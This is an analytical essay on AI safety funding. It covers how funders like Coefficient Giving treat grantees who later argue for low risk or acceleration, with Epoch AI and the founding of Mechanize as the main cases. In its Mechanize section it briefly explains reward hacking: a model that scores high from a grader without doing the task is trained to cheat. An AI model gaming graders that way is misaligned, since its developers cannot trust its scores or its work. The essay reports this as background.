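# AI safety grantees who later argued for low risk or acceleration, and how their funders responded

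## The funders, the grantees and the charge that money follows conclusions

Safety philanthropy is the money that donors and foundations give to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to make biological weapons. It pays for technical research, policy work, training programmes and data on how fast AI is advancing. The donors believe these risks are serious, and the people who seek their money generally do too.

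A few AI safety grantees later said in public that the risk is low, or set out to make AI advance faster. The main cases are Epoch AI, a research institute that three researchers left to found the startup Mechanize, and OpenAI, which received a large grant from a safety funder in 2017, when it was a nonprofit laboratory. Critics of the field charge that a researcher who finds that AI could well cause a catastrophe can expect another grant, while one who finds that it probably will not can expect none. How the funders responded in these cases bears on that charge. If the charge is right, agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than it seems.

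### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the dominant funder of AI safety work. It finds and investigates grants and recommends them to donors. Its main source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The most current count comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, keeps up to date. These are the bulletin's largest entries as of 1 November 2026.

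| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and donor adviser, mostly with Good Ventures' money | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
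| Astralis Foundation | UK nonprofit that pools several donors' money | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | none | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |

Five smaller funders make up the rest. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and about 54 percent of the 2026 total. Both shares are rough because some money appears in two rows and several entries are guesses. Much of the expected fall in its share is due to the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had still not published a list of its grants in this area. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be about 62 percent.

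Coefficient Giving's own figures are of the same order. Its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on the way for 2026. Manifund reached its higher figure for 2025 by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, and warns that those lists omit some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

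Counting funders by organization may understate how concentrated the funding is. Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so a grantee who turns from Coefficient Giving to SFF may still be funded by the same donor, though different people choose the grants. Grantees with several backers tend to rely on the same few funders. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI announced over $30 million in commitments for 2025 and named Coefficient Giving, SFF and the science foundation Schmidt Sciences among its principal supporters. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

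Coefficient Giving does not dispute any of this. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its old name, it called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source, and that it has sometimes offered to match other donors' money one for one to help them achieve this. It has also widened its own donor base. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes.

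The charge that money follows conclusions depends on how hard the main funder is to replace. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, conceded in a comment under his post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that money from elsewhere is scarcer than money from his own organization. A grantee that knows this may be careful about what it publishes even if the funder never threatens it.

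### How a grant runs

Most grants begin with the funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a staff investigator picks out a promising person or organization, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Open calls for proposals are only occasional. If the senior staff are interested, the investigator spends one to three months (four to six for complicated grants) studying what the candidate wants to do, why it would matter and what grants of different sizes would buy. The investigator then sends a fuller write-up to their manager and the leadership, who often decide within two weeks. The foundation or charitable fund that holds the money makes the final decision, and it approves over 99.5 percent of the grants that reach this stage.

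The process has since become quicker. Coefficient Giving reported that by September 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. Only two people may therefore know the reasons for a typical decision, which would make those reasons hard for an outsider to reconstruct.

An organization may spend a general support grant on any of its work, while a project grant, which Coefficient Giving calls "restricted", pays for one piece of work. The difference matters when a grantee changes its mind, because an institute with general support can publish a sceptical paper without going outside the purpose of its grant. Under the rules in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee that wants to change its activities significantly must raise this with its programme officer, and one with a restricted grant must return any unspent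 money at the end unless it gets an extension. The rules cover budgets, deadlines and legal compliance at length but include nothing on what a grantee may conclude about AI, although an individual agreement could.

During the grant, the investigator usually asks for news every six months or so, and by default the funder requires no formal written reports. When the money runs out, if the grant is eligible for renewal, the funder investigates again, this time paying more attention to what the grantee has done since the last award.

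The fullest description of what happens when a grant ends is Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, from its animal welfare team. The organization's general process page recommends it as a guide to how one team works. Some grants, usually for one-off projects, end without renewal. If a grant could continue but the team decides against it, the grantee often gets an exit grant of one more year at the same annual level to ease the transition. Otherwise the grantee applies again with a budget, a list of achievements and goals for the next two years. The AI teams may do some of this differently.

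The timing of a grantee's change of view matters. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was general support for three years, and Open Philanthropy (2017) planned only informal yearly reviews before a fuller one at the end of the term. A grantee on such terms could announce in its second month that AI is harmless and still receive money for almost three years. Those payments would be very weak evidence of the funder's tolerance, because the funder would not yet have had to decide anything.

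### What the charge means

Conclusion-conditioned grantmaking is giving, renewing or ending grants according to what the grantee concludes rather than the quality or usefulness of the work. Suppose two equally careful teams estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and their reports would be equally useful to someone who had to act on them. One team estimates 20 percent and the other 0.5 percent. A funder is conditioning on conclusions if it would pay for a follow-up to the first report but not the second. Its staff can be very worried about AI without the funder doing this, as long as it would treat the two reports alike.

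Choosing which topics to fund can look like rewarding particular conclusions. Coefficient Giving built its 2025 call for technical safety research around a list of areas it hoped to support, and its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance asks for projects that "help mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI." A good proposal on AI and copyright will get no money from either call, but because of its topic, not its conclusions. Still, the choice of topic has some effect on which conclusions grantees hold. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new safety organizations, looks for people who will "engage seriously with the risks of transformative AI" and says that the world is not ready. Most people who think the risks are imaginary will not apply. A funder can therefore end up with grantees who are worried about AI without ever having rejected anyone for being unworried,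 so their worry is weak evidence that money follows conclusions.

Judging the quality of work is harder to separate from judging its conclusions. A funder should refuse a second grant if the first report was careless. But a funder that is confident the risk is high will tend to see a low estimate as a mistake and count it against the quality of the work. It can then condition grants on conclusions in good faith. One check is whether the funder can name the flaw, and whether it accepts the same flaw in work it agrees with.

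Usefulness raises a similar problem, though it doesn't necessarily favour alarming conclusions. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving supports, so research that soundly showed the risk is small would be very useful to it, because it could spend the money on other causes. A donor who funds a group to campaign for stricter AI rules is openly paying for a position, so it is unsurprising if the funding stops after the group changes its position. The charge has force when a funder pays for research and presents the results to the public as evidence.

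### Disagreeing and speeding AI up

Grantees diverge from their funders in view or in action, and the difference affects how one should judge the funder's response. An economist with a safety grant to forecast AI's effects on employment diverges in view if she publishes an essay arguing that the risk of catastrophe is lower than her funder believes, or that AI should come faster, and then goes back to the same forecasts. A group with a grant to study the cost of training large models diverges in action if it writes software that cuts the cost by a third and sells it to AI companies. That work speeds AI up even if the group's director still tells interviewers that the technology could end in disaster.

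A funder that drops the economist because of her essay is doing what the charge describes. If it drops the software group, it has a much simpler defence, because it gives money to reduce a danger and the group is now adding to it. Someone who thinks the funder is wrong about the danger can still accept that defence. Cases are harder to judge when a grantee both publishes arguments like hers and does work like the group's. They are harder still when a few employees change their views and leave, because the organization seeking renewal may never have shared those views.

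### What a funder's response would show

A funder in this position can withdraw the money, decline to renew the grant, continue it, increase it or reshape it. Withdrawal is the easiest response to interpret because the funder has to act on a particular date and often has to give a reason. In October 2026, according to Manifund, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth over public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF"; an earlier grant had already gone out. The reason for a withdrawal still matters, because fraud or a broken agreement would also justify one, and taking offence at a statement is different from disagreeing with an estimate of risk.

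Declining to renew is far more ambiguous. Muehlhauser lists several reasons why groups his organization rates well still lack money: they may be trying to diversify their funders, their additional work may fall below the funder's bar for returns, they may have had a grant too recently to be reconsidered, or they may be waiting for staff time. The donor's preferences can also matter. Coefficient Giving gives the example of conservative groups that might do good work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. The funder by default publishes basic information about each grant it makes on its website, so an outsider usually has to infer a refusal from a gap in the list, and the list has gaps for other reasons. A refusal would support the charge if similar grantees with gloomier conclusions got renewals at about the same time.

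If the money continues, the first thing to check is whether the funder decided to renew the grant after the grantee's views diverged. Payments on an old commitment are weak evidence, and an exit grant can look just like a renewal in a public list because the grantee may receive the same annual sum for another year. A real renewal on similar terms is good evidence that the changed view was not disqualifying.

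An increase in funding is stronger evidence of the same kind, but how strong depends on how much the funder's whole budget grew. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is on course to nearly triple between 2025 and 2026, so a grantee whose annual funding only doubled over that period would have fallen behind the average. An increase also would not prove that a funder is indifferent to conclusions, since it may want a grantee's data enough to tolerate the grantee's opinions.

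Reshaped funding is money that continues in another form, such as a project grant in place of general support, a smaller sum or new conditions. After a divergence in action, this is roughly what one would expect from a funder that cares about usefulness, since it can keep paying for the work it values and stop paying for the rest. After a divergence in view alone, it looks more like a penalty, especially if the new conditions affect what the grantee may publish. But grantmakers often revise proposals, and Muehlhauser mentions "creative steering and reshaping by the investigator" as an ordinary part of handling applications, so a new structure alone doesn't show that the disagreement prompted it.

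### Why grantees who change sides are a useful test

Rejected applicants are little help in testing the charge, because outsiders seldom see their proposals and so usually can't tell whether a sceptic was turned down for scepticism or for a weak proposal. Grantees who later became sceptics are more useful, because the funder had already vetted them, judged them competent and paid them. If the money stops soon after a grantee publishes a sceptical essay, the changed view stands out as a possible cause, since the grantee's competence and much else are probably the same as when the funder approved the grant.

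A grantee's stated views on AI risk are only a possible cause of a funder's renewal decision. People who change their minds about AI may also change their plans, and funders largely examine plans when they investigate a renewal. The strongest evidence would come from a grantee that comes up for renewal after speaking out, continues the same work, and has changed only what it says about the danger.

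## Three views of how safety funders treat grantees who change their minds

Some critics think safety philanthropy rewards alarm, so they expect grantees who stop being alarmed to lose support. The funders say they pay for inquiry and accept disagreement. A third group, inside the safety community, complains that funders accept far too much disagreement and have ended up paying for acceleration. Few people in these groups have written directly about grant renewals, but their broader claims imply fairly definite predictions about them.

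### "Paid to be doomers"

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, gave a blunt version of the first view in a 2023 essay for the firm. He borrowed economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", named after two groups that favoured the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists sincerely believe that a new restriction will protect society, while Bootleggers want it because they profit from it. Andreessen wrote that professional AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately." He thought that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger.

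This argument for discounting what safety researchers say has some force, because people do find it hard to reject the premise of their own job. But Andreessen offers no evidence that the funders would stop paying someone who rejected it. He also concedes that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. The same discount applies to him, because his firm invests in AI companies.

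Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has tried to document the funding of the "AI existential risk" field. One of her articles puts it at half a billion dollars, and a later one is titled "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding". Her figure had passed $1 billion by November 2025, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, a report for Fortune. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor and described the field as a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

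Several large safety donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement's leaders attracted newcomers with talk of global poverty and then steered them towards AI risk. Her evidence is mostly what members wrote to one another. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, described its work as a funnel and said that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage. Sam Hilton, who had organized local groups, wrote in 2020 that his careers adviser seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him into AI work. Weiss-Blatt also cites a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who found that donations within the movement's inner circle go largely to effective altruists,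 to build their careers and start new organizations.

If that is right, a researcher in the inner circle who decides that AI is fairly safe could lose an income, a professional network and a group of friends at about the same time, even if no funder threatened anyone. But the posts Weiss-Blatt collects are much better evidence of how the movement presented itself than of how grantmakers treat sceptics. Many date from 2011 to 2018, and several are complaints about the practice she describes, so dissent within the movement was at least possible.

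David Sacks brought the charge into American politics. In November 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". He cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many ways besides the size of their safety grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If so, the donors' money explains little of the distrust. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still reporting Sacks's phrase in April, after he had left office and launched his own political fundraising group focused on AI. Coefficient Giving declined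 to comment to the newspaper.

Other critics object to safety funders paying for staff at institutions that ought to judge AI risk independently. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Open Philanthropy paid for staff in congressional offices, including all three Senate offices that the majority leader had asked to look into AI. One interviewee called the funding "overwhelmingly lopsided", and more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said it was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, a fellowship that sends people to Congress, has answered that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center, which uses money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others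 to pay the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and the Guardian.

These critics do not expect new donors to fix the problem. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) predicts that people who got rich from AI will give through a small group of like-minded organizations, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. A sceptic who lost one funder would have few others to try, however much money entered the field.

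If this view is right, we should expect a grantee who announces that the risk is low to lose its funding at the next renewal, or get noticeably less, even if its work is as good as before. The funder will probably give a reason other than the change of mind. A grantee who becomes more alarmed should do at least as well as before. Few grantees should change sides in public, and most of those who do should first have found another source of income, such as investors, a company job or a university post. A sceptic who spoke out while still depending on safety money, and then got a renewal, would be a clear counterexample.

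### "Fine and normal for grantees to disagree"

The funders' position goes back to Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay on "hits-based giving," by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He argued that philanthropy resembles venture capital, in that a few enormous successes probably account for most of the good it does. He compared spending $1 million to prevent 500 deaths for certain with spending the same amount on a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. He counted these as equally promising because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He was willing to make grants that were more than 90 percent likely to fail, if success would be valuable enough.

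Karnofsky concluded that Open Philanthropy should not insist on strong evidence, defer to expert opinion or avoid controversy when choosing grants, because each of those habits would rule out some of the biggest successes. Where possible, it would back strong leaders "with no strings (or minimal strings) attached" instead of paying unremarkable people to carry out its own plans. His ideal grantee had an unusual perspective that few others appreciated. A funder who believes this has little reason to police a research institute's conclusions, because an institute that finds AI less dangerous than the funder thought is offering the kind of unusual perspective the funder says it wants.

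Karnofsky also wrote in the essay that Open Philanthropy did not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding echo chambers or conflicts of interest, a risk that the critics emphasise. Many of its staff belonged to the effective altruism community, and he lived with friends from it. He said he valued advice from people who shared his values and way of weighing evidence, and that excluding them could make the organization's work much less valuable. As safeguards, staff would disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues with no ties to the applicant. He accepted that the organization would still sometimes back projects that excited his friends but interested almost nobody else.

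A funder that promises minimal strings can still be quite strict about whom it funds again when a grant ends. It can leave a grantee alone for three years because it trusts the grantee's judgment, then lose that trust when the grantee decides that the case for AI catastrophe is weak.

The organization's current guidance, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the comparison with venture capital but has nothing like the "no strings" principle or the passage on echo chambers. It is much shorter than the essay it draws on, so the omissions may mean nothing. Coefficient Giving now says it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs. It also says "We don't require consensus", but this describes how its staff make decisions and is not a promise to fund people who disagree with them. Both versions tell staff to consider how much damage a project could do if it were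 badly misguided, which would give a safety funder grounds to refuse work that speeds up AI, whatever the people doing it believe.

Luke Muehlhauser addressed disagreement much more directly in *lukeprog's quick takes*, around the end of 2024. He said it was "fine and normal for grantees to disagree with us, even in substantial ways." He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophes, including some who doubted that AI posed a risk on that scale at all. Its grantees often campaigned for different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones. Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risk was and what would reduce it, so it had spent most of its AI money on developing talent and on basic research (Epoch AI was one of his examples) rather than on advocacy for particular measures.

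This claim is more interesting because Muehlhauser is himself worried about catastrophe. He wrote that since 2010 his personal reasoning has led him to think that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything like current conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. He is less sure when he gives weight to other people's views. If he recommends grants to hundreds of doubters despite this worry, he cannot be demanding that every grantee share his conclusions. Still, "hundreds" is his own count. It may include many people whose opinions about catastrophe hardly affect their work, and it does not separate those who were sceptical when they first got a grant from those who became sceptical later and had to seek a renewal.

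Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and has been a grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, agreed in the same discussion that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it. But his "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, and that a grantee could lose its funding for publicly criticising the foundation or Dustin Moskovitz. He estimated that Good Ventures accounted for around 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team. He confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, but added that other donors had money for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than funding. A grantee might therefore lose Good Ventures'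 money for reasons of politics or reputation that were unrelated to its estimate of AI risk.

If the funders describe themselves accurately, a change of view alone should make no difference at renewal. A grantee whose research or data is still useful should get another grant on similar terms, with no conditions on what it may conclude. Some grantees who change their minds will be turned down for the same reasons other grantees are. Muehlhauser says most outside guesses about why Open Philanthropy declined something are wrong. A grantee that starts to speed up AI may also be refused, because its work has changed as well as its views.

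These predictions are hard to disprove with a single case. Funders can attribute a refusal to a lack of staff time or a weak plan, and their critics can dismiss a renewal as an attempt to protect the funder's reputation. Only a pattern across several cases, or unusually good evidence about one, would make either explanation seem implausible.

### The complaint from inside

The third group of critics shares the funders' fear of AI, often more strongly, and objects that money meant to reduce the danger has added to it. They have long complained about the 2017 grant to OpenAI. One critic wrote of it, "Without repercussions for terrible decisions, decision makers have no skin in the game." The launch of Mechanize in 2025 revived the argument, and Habryka asked whether the startup would have to pay for any use of Epoch AI's benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do.

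He raises a real difficulty. A research grant pays for data, software, trained staff and a reputation, all of which outlast the grant. Staff who change their minds can take much of this with them, even to work that the funder would never have supported, and the funder cannot get it back by refusing the next grant.

Benchmarks can speed AI up even if no grantee changes their mind. A hard test gives the public better information about AI's abilities, but also gives companies a target to train their systems towards. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, at least two grants went to professors who were also developing agents. How much such grants speed AI up is unclear, since companies also build their own tests. The insiders worry about defectors, but they also doubt that funders can tell safety work from acceleration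 when they approve a grant.

They have doubts about the donors as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who provides much of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away, were both early investors in the AI company Anthropic. In the insiders' view, this gives leading safety donors a stake in a company that is advancing AI. Defenders usually reply that well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so the investment changes little, and the profits can pay for safety work. Outside critics use the same investments to argue nearly the opposite of the insiders' view, that the safety movement wants regulation because it would favour Anthropic. The investments are a fair reason for suspicion, but they do not show whether the donors would go easy on AI companies or exaggerate the danger.

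Some insiders add that Open Philanthropy has been reluctant to fund people who are trying to stop the companies. This is hard to reconcile with the first view, because if funders simply rewarded alarm, the most alarmed applicants should find it easiest to get money. Muehlhauser has written that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their case "loudly and repeatedly", but he also thinks that most concrete progress comes from people working for years behind the scenes. A funder with that outlook might prefer grantees who are worried but cautious in public. Sceptics and committed campaigners could then both report truthfully that the money had gone to people less like themselves.

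Insiders disagree about what funders should do. Moderates think the field should welcome arguments that the risk is low, but object when people act on them in ways that could do serious harm. Others think safety organizations should hire, and funders should select, people who share their values. If this view means turning down good researchers because they think the risk is low, its supporters are openly defending grantmaking that depends on a researcher's conclusions. Andreessen and Weiss-Blatt would presumably see that as an admission of wrongdoing.

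If these critics are right, a funder will do very little when a grantee changes its mind. It will keep paying until the grant runs out and then probably renew it, even if some of the grantee's staff have left to speed up AI. It will not add conditions, ask for unspent money back or publicly describe the grant as a mistake. If it does eventually stop funding the grantee, it will be too late to matter, because the people and the tools will already have gone.

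### Four points of disagreement

The simplest disagreement is over whether funding stops after a grantee changes their mind. Outside critics expect that it usually will, while the funders say that a change of view alone is no reason to stop it. The insiders also expect funding to continue, but think that in many cases it should not. Grant records can show much of what happened. A clear run of renewals would count against the outside critics, but it would not settle the disagreement between the funders and the insiders, which is largely about whether the renewals were wise.

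When funding does stop, the three groups disagree about whether the grantee's view was the reason. The outside critics would see a refusal after a sceptical essay as a penalty for the essay. The funders could point to a change in plans or a better use of the money, and Habryka's remarks about Good Ventures suggest that the donor's reputation and politics could also be reasons. Insiders would hope that the funder had finally reacted to work that speeds AI up. A stated reason helps in choosing between these explanations, especially if the funder would have preferred not to give it.

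Whether funders should bind grantees is partly a question of values, so grant records alone cannot settle it. Karnofsky argued for minimal conditions on the grounds that the people closest to the work usually know best how to do it. Insiders reply that a funder with no control over a grantee may end up funding the harm it wanted to prevent. Much depends on what the conditions cover. Grantees barred from selling publicly useful benchmarks to AI companies could still publish any estimate of risk they liked. Requiring them to keep regarding AI as dangerous, however, would prove the outside critics right and make the grantees' research much weaker evidence.

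The last disagreement is over whether funders' treatment of existing grantees is evidence of whom they fund in the first place. Weiss-Blatt's best evidence concerns recruitment, which happens before anyone applies for a grant. A funder could renew every grantee who turned sceptical and still never give a first grant to a sceptic. Open Philanthropy observed that its interest in a cause, including its willingness to pay, was "a major driver" of the opportunities it found there. It was writing about causes, but applicants may well respond to a funder's known opinions in the same way. Muehlhauser's hundreds of dissenters would be good evidence against such an effect if many of them had openly disagreed when they first applied. Renewals are more indirect evidence, since a doubter deciding whether to apply can see how the funder treated the last grantee who expressed doubts.

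## Three Epoch AI researchers leave to automate the economy

Seven researchers founded Epoch AI in 2022 to study trends in machine learning and forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They thought grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers needed to know when and how such systems would arrive. Their early work included a dataset of the computing power used to train more than 100 AI models. Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch's director, and Tamay Besiroglu were among the founders.

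In their announcement, the founders took no position on how dangerous AI was. But Epoch had close ties to safety philanthropy from the start. It named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and one of its two advisers, Tom Davidson, worked there.

Data on AI progress is useful to people who want to speed AI up as well as people who want to make it safe, and readers raised this problem as soon as Epoch launched. One asked how the team decided what to publish, since its charts might make people more excited about building larger models. The Economist had already covered its data under the title "The blessings of scale". A team member replied that the team had dropped a project or cut something from an article at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic. But the same person thought safety researchers worried too much about publishing, because AI companies already had huge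 incentives to build larger models and public discussion was unlikely to add much. Besiroglu and two colleagues later used a much more ambitious version of this argument to defend their company.

Some of Epoch's staff were openly sceptical about the risk well before anyone left. Matthew Barnett was particularly frank, and Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had also expressed doubts about the standard safety arguments for a while. In one podcast, Sevilla, Besiroglu and Erdil described themselves as between academics with good models who did not take AI seriously and a safety community that took AI seriously but had poor models. Barnett and Erdil debated each other in another podcast, and a listener who shared some of their doubts thought that by the last hour or so they were close to mocking the safety community's arguments. A funder who followed Epoch's public output could therefore have known that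 several of its researchers rejected the usual case for alarm.

### The launch

On 17 April 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a startup that would make "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to enable the full automation of the economy. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), a Fortune report. Epoch reposted the announcement on social media and wished the founders luck.

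Their goal was acceleration. Besiroglu told the New York Times that they wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* treated the remark as the company's pitch.

Mechanize makes simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise. They are for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Mechanize's *Junior Software Engineer*, a job advertisement, describes how this works for software:

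1. An engineer at Mechanize writes a task, such as adding a feature to a program or fixing a bug, and builds a simulated environment for it.
2. An AI company puts its model into the environment, where the model attempts the task.
3. A grader scores the result, and the company uses the score as the reward in training.

Mechanize sells the environments to leading AI companies and does not train models itself. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, one engineer builds each task in about a week, and most of the effort goes into the grader. The grader has to be hard to fool because if a model can earn a high score without doing the job, training will teach it to cheat.

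Some of this work resembles what the founders did at Epoch, which created FrontierMath, a well-known mathematics benchmark for AI models. In May 2026 Mechanize published a benchmark that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch. Both organizations need people who can devise tasks that expose what AI models cannot do. Epoch uses the results to inform the public, while Mechanize's main business is helping AI companies fix those weaknesses.

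The launch statement named as investors Stripe's chief executive Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Daniel Gross, Sholto Douglas, Marcus Abramovitch and Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub. AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn't Helping Workers It's Planning To Replace Them* adds Jeff Dean, who was then at Google, but the launch statement on Mechanize's website does not list him. A later Chinese technology report, 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), includes Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, among the investors.

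### The founders' case, and the replies to it

The case for Mechanize depends on four claims about where AI's value lies, how dangerous AI is, what people would lose if it were delayed, and whether anyone can change the course of technology.

**Barnett and his co-founders are betting that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work**, rather than from "geniuses in a data center". That phrase echoes Anthropic head Dario Amodei, who imagined millions of copies of a brilliant AI system running at once. They point out that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They also expect complete automation to be worth far more than tools that assist people. *The future of AI is already written*, a later essay (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), gives the example of cleaning a room. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room,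 so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

Being right about the value would not make their approach safer than building the geniuses. A company that learned to automate every job would also have learned to automate AI research. Mechanize also began with software engineering, which AI companies need for their own research. Critics of the launch argued that nobody could automate the whole economy without also helping the race to build systems far more capable than people.

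Kevin Roose, who interviewed Besiroglu for the New York Times, had a more practical doubt about whether reinforcement learning would work for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure. The founders had acknowledged this difficulty at launch, when they promised environments for long tasks "that lack clear criteria for success". Mechanize was still concentrating on software in August 2026. That fits Roose's doubt, though a startup of about 35 people would probably begin with work that is easy to grade anyway.

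The founders' account of what happens to workers is harder to defend. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in the roles AI cannot perform, and that people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The wage argument makes sense for partial automation, but Mechanize is aiming for full automation, which would leave no such roles. People would then live on property and welfare, and would depend on whoever controlled the machines to keep honouring their claims. One critic compared their position to that of animals whose labour we do not need, and with which we seldom trade because taking what we want is easier.

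**Besiroglu and Erdil think the danger of AI taking over is overrated.** They discussed whether AI systems could seize power in an interview with Patel, but not in the launch statement or the October essay. Patel challenged them on several points, although he had invested in their company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the interview in *You Better Mechanize*. He thought their decision to start the company followed easily from their beliefs, which he took to be that AI as capable as people is relatively far off, that the problems involved will be remarkably easy to solve, and that faster development won't make those problems harder. He considers these beliefs wrong. He also wrote that the founders did not mind some outcomes that he minds very much, so the disagreement is partly about values.

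The best reply to the founders is that full automation, their own goal, would make people's safety depend on AI systems reliably doing what people want. Those systems would run the power stations, write the software and guard the computers, so the more of the economy we automate, the more important it is to make them reliable first. One commenter who was otherwise fairly optimistic said that the behaviour of models released in early 2025 had made them doubt that this would be very easy. A few models are weak evidence about much more capable ones, but the founders need to be right that the problem is easy before full automation arrives, because a mistake may be impossible to correct.

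In the October essay, the founders write that full automation could produce cures that dramatically extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If so, each year of delay would leave some of them to die of something AI would have cured. This is a serious moral argument that advocates of slower development need to answer.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by one year would still save more living people than would die because of the delay if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction in risk worth waiting for. The deaths that delay would cause therefore justify speed only if waiting does little to reduce the danger,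 which is the founders' second claim.

The founders spend most of the October essay arguing that nobody can do much to change the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than the captain of a ship. Inventions become possible in a certain order, they argue, and people then find them quickly. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Societies that had been apart for thousands of years also developed similar institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, tax collectors and a professional army.

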